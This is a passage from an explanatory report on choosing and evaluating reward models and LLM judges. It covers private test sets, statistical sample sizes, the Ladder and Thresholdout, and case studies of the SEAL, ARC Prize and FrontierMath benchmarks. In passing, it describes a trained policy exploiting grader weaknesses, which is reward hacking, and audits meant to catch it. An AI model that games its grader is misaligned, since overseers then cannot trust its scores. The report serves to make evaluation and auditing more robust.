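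A best-of-N version would need much less compute because it requires no policy training. Scoring 1,024 responses to each of 500 math problems with Malik and colleagues' 113 graders would take about 58 million scores, and researchers could measure quality by checking the answers. They could then see at what N, if any, the top benchmark scorers do worse than graders chosen at random. This version would miss grader errors that only reinforcement learning would expose.

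## Keeping a private test set and limiting its use

Even without an experiment on compounding, a user who has to choose a grader can avoid the better-documented problems by using each source of evidence for one purpose only:

1. Shortlist with public benchmarks, which are cheap and good at separating bad graders from decent ones. Keep about five candidates, preferably from different builders and base models, and fix the list before going on.
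2. Choose with a private set of prompts and responses from the intended application that no grader builder has seen.
3. Confirm with a second private set that nobody has used. Test only the winner and the grader it would replace, and test them once. Selection hasn't inflated this score, so it is the one to report.
4. Audit the trained policy by having people judge its own outputs at several points in training, without telling them which policy wrote what.

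Early results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles for AI systems, show why a public score is enough to shortlist systems but not to choose one. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that two systems scored 42% and 39% on public tasks. On unpublished tasks, the first scored 43% and the second 17%.

For the confirmation step, the user should fix the rules before seeing any results. Usami and colleagues fixed the judge's instructions, the pass marks and the maximum share of invalid replies before collecting an LLM judge's verdicts on 485 further RewardBench 2 items. They excluded all the items they had used before, along with close variants of those items' prompts. They warn that new prompts can still resemble old ones in meaning, and that the judge may have seen the items in training, since RewardBench 2 is public.

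A user who can't create two private sets can split one repeatedly, as in SIREN, Zhang and colleagues' method for reporting the results of a prompt search. SIREN's statistical guarantee holds only if the shortlist was final before anyone used the set, and it doesn't directly extend to picking a single winner.

### How many items a private set needs

Suppose exactly one of two graders is right on a share $d$ of the items, and their accuracies differ by $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard 5% significance test, a user needs about

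$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

items. If $d$ is 10% and the difference is 2 points, this gives about 2,000. The better grader would be the only one right on about 120 of them, and the other grader the only one right on about 80.

| Items on which only one grader is right | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 4-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 1,000 | 240 |
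| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items, about enough to detect a 2-point difference between two graders this similar. Its instruction-following domain has only 160 items, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

People don't have to label all 2,000 items. If each item is a pair of responses, two graders that make the same choice are both right or both wrong, so only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. The user can run both graders on 2,000 unlabeled pairs and have people label only the 200 or so on which the graders disagree, which gives the same estimate of the difference with a tenth of the labels. Because the pairs come from a random sample, these are typical disagreements, unlike the extreme ones that Luo and colleagues selected. These labels aren't enough to estimate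 either grader's overall accuracy, though, and comparing a third grader requires labeling more pairs.

Disputed pairs are probably harder than average for people too. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true difference of 2 points will look like 1.6, and the user will need about 3,100 items. Comparing five candidates with the current grader also requires a stricter test, which takes about 2,900 items even with perfect labels.

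The winner's curse is small on a private set of this size. If five equally good graders differ from one another on 10% of 2,000 items, the winner's score will be about 0.6 points too high on average, rising to about 1.1 points with 50 graders. The second private set is therefore most useful after comparing many graders.

### Auditing the policy with human judgments

Both private sets contain responses written before training, so they can't show how the grader will handle what the policy learns to write. The audit should include a random sample of the policy's outputs, to estimate overall quality, and a separate sample of the outputs the grader scores highest, to find the grader's errors. If people prefer the new policy's outputs to the old one's 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer the new outputs 60% of the time, about 200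 comparisons give the same chance.

Expert judgments are expensive, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed to check how well an LLM judge's scores correlate with people's. Several other language models first score every output. The method then draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and keeps the one where the judge's correlation with those models is closest to its correlation on the full set. People then label only that subset.

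Unell and colleagues choose a subset for people to label that represents the judge's agreement with other models. Across 15 datasets, this cut the average error by 18.7% compared with labeling a random subset, and reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. The method works only if such subsets also tend to represent the judge's agreement with people. A policy that exploits a weakness shared by all the models might break this assumption. The method was tested on existing datasets, such as medical texts and summaries, so a random sample is safer when auditing for reward hacking.

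### The Ladder

A team that keeps improving its grader will want to use its private set more than once. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this situation in machine learning competitions. The organizer keeps the labels hidden and does the following:

1. Set a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point.
2. Measure each new submission's accuracy on the hidden labels.
3. If it beats the record by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, make it the new record and show it.
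4. Otherwise, show the old record again.

With a step of one point, the record can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Most replies repeat the old record and reveal very little about the labels. This limits how many different sequences of submissions the replies could have led to. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives, after $k$ submissions on $n$ items,

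$$P\big(|\text{record} - \text{best true accuracy}| > \varepsilon + \eta\big) \le \exp\!\Big(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\big)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\eta} + 1\Big)$$

With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The worst-case error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with $\sqrt{k}$, so the Ladder is a large improvement when there are many submissions.

The guarantee is still too weak for most grader tests. With 2,000 items and 100 submissions, it ensures with 95% probability only that the record is within about 26 points of the true value. For a leaderboard that reports every score, the limit is about 43 points. Both limits allow for a determined attacker, and honest builders should cause much less overfitting.

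A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the record holder item by item, calculates the standard deviation $s$ of the differences, and updates the record only if the improvement exceeds $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. For two graders that differ on 10% of 2,000 items, the required improvement is 0.7 percentage points. The rule is lenient, because an equally good grader would pass it by luck about 16% of the time. Doubling the required improvement to 1.4 points would cut this to about 2%.

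Blum and Hardt modified their random-submission attack to work better against the Ladder, but it biased this version's scores only slightly. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality through the Ladder, which changed the order of only a few of the top ten. None of the changes was statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but not that it improves one.

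The Ladder hides small improvements from builders. If a grader is really half a point better, the Ladder may still report the old record, although several such improvements together would eventually raise it. The Ladder also offers less protection if one builder uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

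### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect a test set, or holdout, by revealing information about it only when the training data give a misleading answer. A builder can ask for any average, such as a model's accuracy. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. Calculate the average on the training data and on the holdout.
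2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold $T$ plus random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training average. The builder learns only that the two are close.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise ensures that no single holdout item has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy. The builder can therefore learn about the population the items came from, but hardly anything about particular items.

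The number of holdout items needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions the builder asks. It also grows with the budget, which limits how many overfitted results the builder can ask about. Even with a budget of one, the proof requires about 35 million items to keep 100 answers within 2 points of the truth with 95% probability.

In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A classifier built from 500 features that seemed to predict the labels on both sets scored over 63% accuracy on the ordinary holdout. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and it still let the builder find a good classifier when some features did predict the labels.

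The threshold in that experiment was 4 points, so a reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much. That is precise enough to detect serious overfitting, but not to choose between two graders 2 points apart.

The proof holds for a first estimate from any source, so a grader's public benchmark score could replace its training accuracy. The owner of a private set would then reveal a private score only when it clearly differed from the public one. But if the private items were simply harder, every grader would show a gap, and the budget would soon run out.

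A simpler method in the same paper, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and limits how often the rarer answer can occur. Someone with a private grader test could use it to check whether a new grader beats the current one by at least 2 points, without revealing either score.

No public grader leaderboard seems to use any of these methods. They wouldn't work on RewardBench 2 or the other public benchmarks, because builders can download the labels and calculate their own scores.

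### Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards

In May 2024, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluation services, launched its SEAL leaderboards for language models, using unpublished prompts for coding, math, instruction following and several languages. According to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model normally qualifies for the leaderboards only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, because the developer could save them from its API logs. Scale can make exceptions for major launches, but it grays out those entries and notes the risk. It still stated the first-exposure rule in April 2026.

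This limits reuse more strictly than the Ladder does. It prevents developers from tuning to repeated scores, but they normally can't enter a new model until Scale writes new prompts. Scale planned to refresh the leaderboards several times a year and have outside organizations review its work. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes the updates as irregular and the outside review as still only planned.

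Private tests also saturate. On a September 2025 version of Scale AI's math leaderboard, the top five models scored between 94.9 and 96.6, each with a margin of error of at least one point.

The main objection to SEAL is a conflict of interest. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. They argue that such a company could produce biased rankings even in good faith, because the people who write its training data and the people who judge its tests may have the same tastes.

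Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary companies, one with GPT-4o as its annotator and the other with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each annotator wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. Both annotators then compared the two Mistral copies' answers to about 800 new prompts.

| Judge | Preferred the GPT-4o-trained model | Preferred the Claude-trained model |
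|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Neither model had trained on the test prompts, yet switching the judge changed the result by 11.6 points. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two may evaluate differently. But both figures are the same gap of 93 verdicts divided by different totals, so we can't tell from them which judge is more biased. Finding out would require a neutral third judge, and the effect might be larger or smaller when measured against human annotators.

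The same problem could affect a private test for graders. A reward model trained on one company's preference labels would probably agree with that company's test labels more than an equally useful model trained on other labels would. The person choosing the grader should therefore get test labels from people who didn't help create any candidate's training data.

### ARC Prize's semi-private and private tasks

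ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, keeps two kinds of hidden tasks, semi-private and private. It tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, so it has to send them to outside companies. It requires those companies not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties can access the private tasks, which determine the final ranking in its Kaggle competition. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has 120 tasks of each kind.

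ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores. For open-source entries on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the two are within 3 points of each other. The rule resembles Thresholdout's comparison, but without the noise or the budget. The 3-point limit may be too strict for a set of 120 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample, a system with a true score of 50% on both sets would exceed the limit about half the time because of luck on the semi-private tasks alone. Carefully matching the two sets could reduce this problem.

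Hidden tasks can lose their value without leaking. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that models can overfit to a private test if it is too similar to public data. ARC-AGI tasks are grids of numbers that stand for colors. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or its colors. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI data, but the public tasks could have been the source. Chollet and colleagues couldn't determine how much this training raised the scores, or whether it was deliberate.

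If a private grader test used the same format as RewardBench 2, builders could train on thousands of similar items without ever seeing the private ones. ARC Prize's main response to this weakness is to release a new version of its test roughly once a year, and the third version replaced the static puzzles with interactive games.

ARC Prize has unusually detailed rules on conflicts of interest. It accepts donations from AI labs but discloses its donors and gives them no special access to hidden tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab can't take part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the evaluation if the model was already public. Three outside academics review the policy, but not every result.

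### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout of 50. The Decoder's *openai quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the contributing mathematicians believed only Epoch would use their work.

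Epoch said in a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that its contract had limited what it could disclose, but that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

The economist Paul Romer further objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see even the holdout's problem statements, and that Epoch would withhold only the solutions. This would make the holdout less independent, because a company with the statements can have experts or its own models solve the problems. Withholding only the labels would protect a grader benchmark even less, since judging which of two responses is better is often easier than solving a research-level math problem.

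None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check. A private grader test should therefore have a written agreement covering who owns the items, who can see them and what those people may do with them. The evaluator should publish those terms with the first results.

### Private tests for graders

Nobody seems to have built the kind of private benchmark for reward models that Zhilin Wang proposed in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, or a private leaderboard for LLM judges. The private grader tests described so far, such as those at Alibaba, Shopee and Skywork, belong to companies that use them on their own graders.

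A private test set would be easier to protect for reward models than for most chatbots, because evaluators can download many reward models and run them on their own computers without sending any test items to the builder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition in a similar way. Vendors submit their algorithms, and the institute runs them on images it often keeps secret even after the test.

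LLM judges that run only through an API still pose a risk, as does any judge that helps score a private test, because the judge may see the answer key. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, requires users to run the judge locally or through an API that guarantees not to train on the inputs. It also encrypts the solutions and withholds part of the test entirely.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Zhilin Wang could test Skywork's models for reliance on repeated letters only because anyone can read and edit JudgeBench. If a private test has wrong labels, outsiders will see only that some graders score lower than expected. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test measures, how its creators built it and the evidence that it works. This would help outsiders judge the method, but they still couldn't check individual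 labels.

An evaluator could let outsiders check its private test set later by publishing each set of items when it retires them. To show that it hadn't changed the items or labels, it could post a cryptographic fingerprint of them before the first test. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a related system for benchmark scores, in which people commit to results on a blockchain before revealing them. A fingerprint can show that nobody altered the labels, but they could still have been wrong from the start.

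### Renewing items and disclosing attempts

Regularly replacing the items limits the damage from both leaks and repeated use. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) does this for language models by generating new questions from each half-year's scientific papers. Models have to put passages in order, fill in gaps or predict what comes next, so the papers supply the answers. Grader items are harder to replace because someone usually has to decide which response is better, except in tasks with checkable answers, such as math or following a word limit.

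New items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores from different periods hard to compare. An evaluator can correct for this by running several older graders on every new set. If their scores fall by 3 points on average, a new grader's score is probably about 3 points lower than it would have been on the old set.

Disclosing how many graders a builder tried takes almost no effort, and it lets users estimate the winner's curse. On RewardBench 2, for example, the best of 20 equally good versions with 80% accuracy would score about 1.1 points too high, and the best of 200 about 1.6, if their errors overlapped as much as those of ImageNet classifiers. The builder should also say whether earlier scores guided later versions, since these figures assume that they didn't. However, nobody can verify the number disclosed, because builders can test any number of versions on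 their own computers. Chatbot Arena's organizers, by contrast, had records of the private versions that companies tested there.

Zhilin Wang's proposed openness labels also take little effort to apply. However, they don't show whether anyone has searched the training data for leaks, and a builder can still overfit an open grader by tuning it repeatedly.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main weakness |
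|---|---|---|
| Private items | Leaks and tuning to known answers | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| Ladder or reusable holdout | Overfitting through repeated scores | Hides small improvements |
| Renewed items | Gradual leaks and overuse | Costs labels and makes scores harder to compare |
| Disclosing the number of attempts | Selective reporting | Relies on honesty |
| Labels for open data | Undetected leaks | Doesn't show whether a leak occurred |

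A small team can combine several of these measures without building a leaderboard. It could run the shortlisted graders on 2,000 new pairs from its own application, pay people to label the pairs on which the graders disagree, and record each use of the set. After using the results to change a grader, the team should move those pairs to its development data and collect new ones for the next choice.
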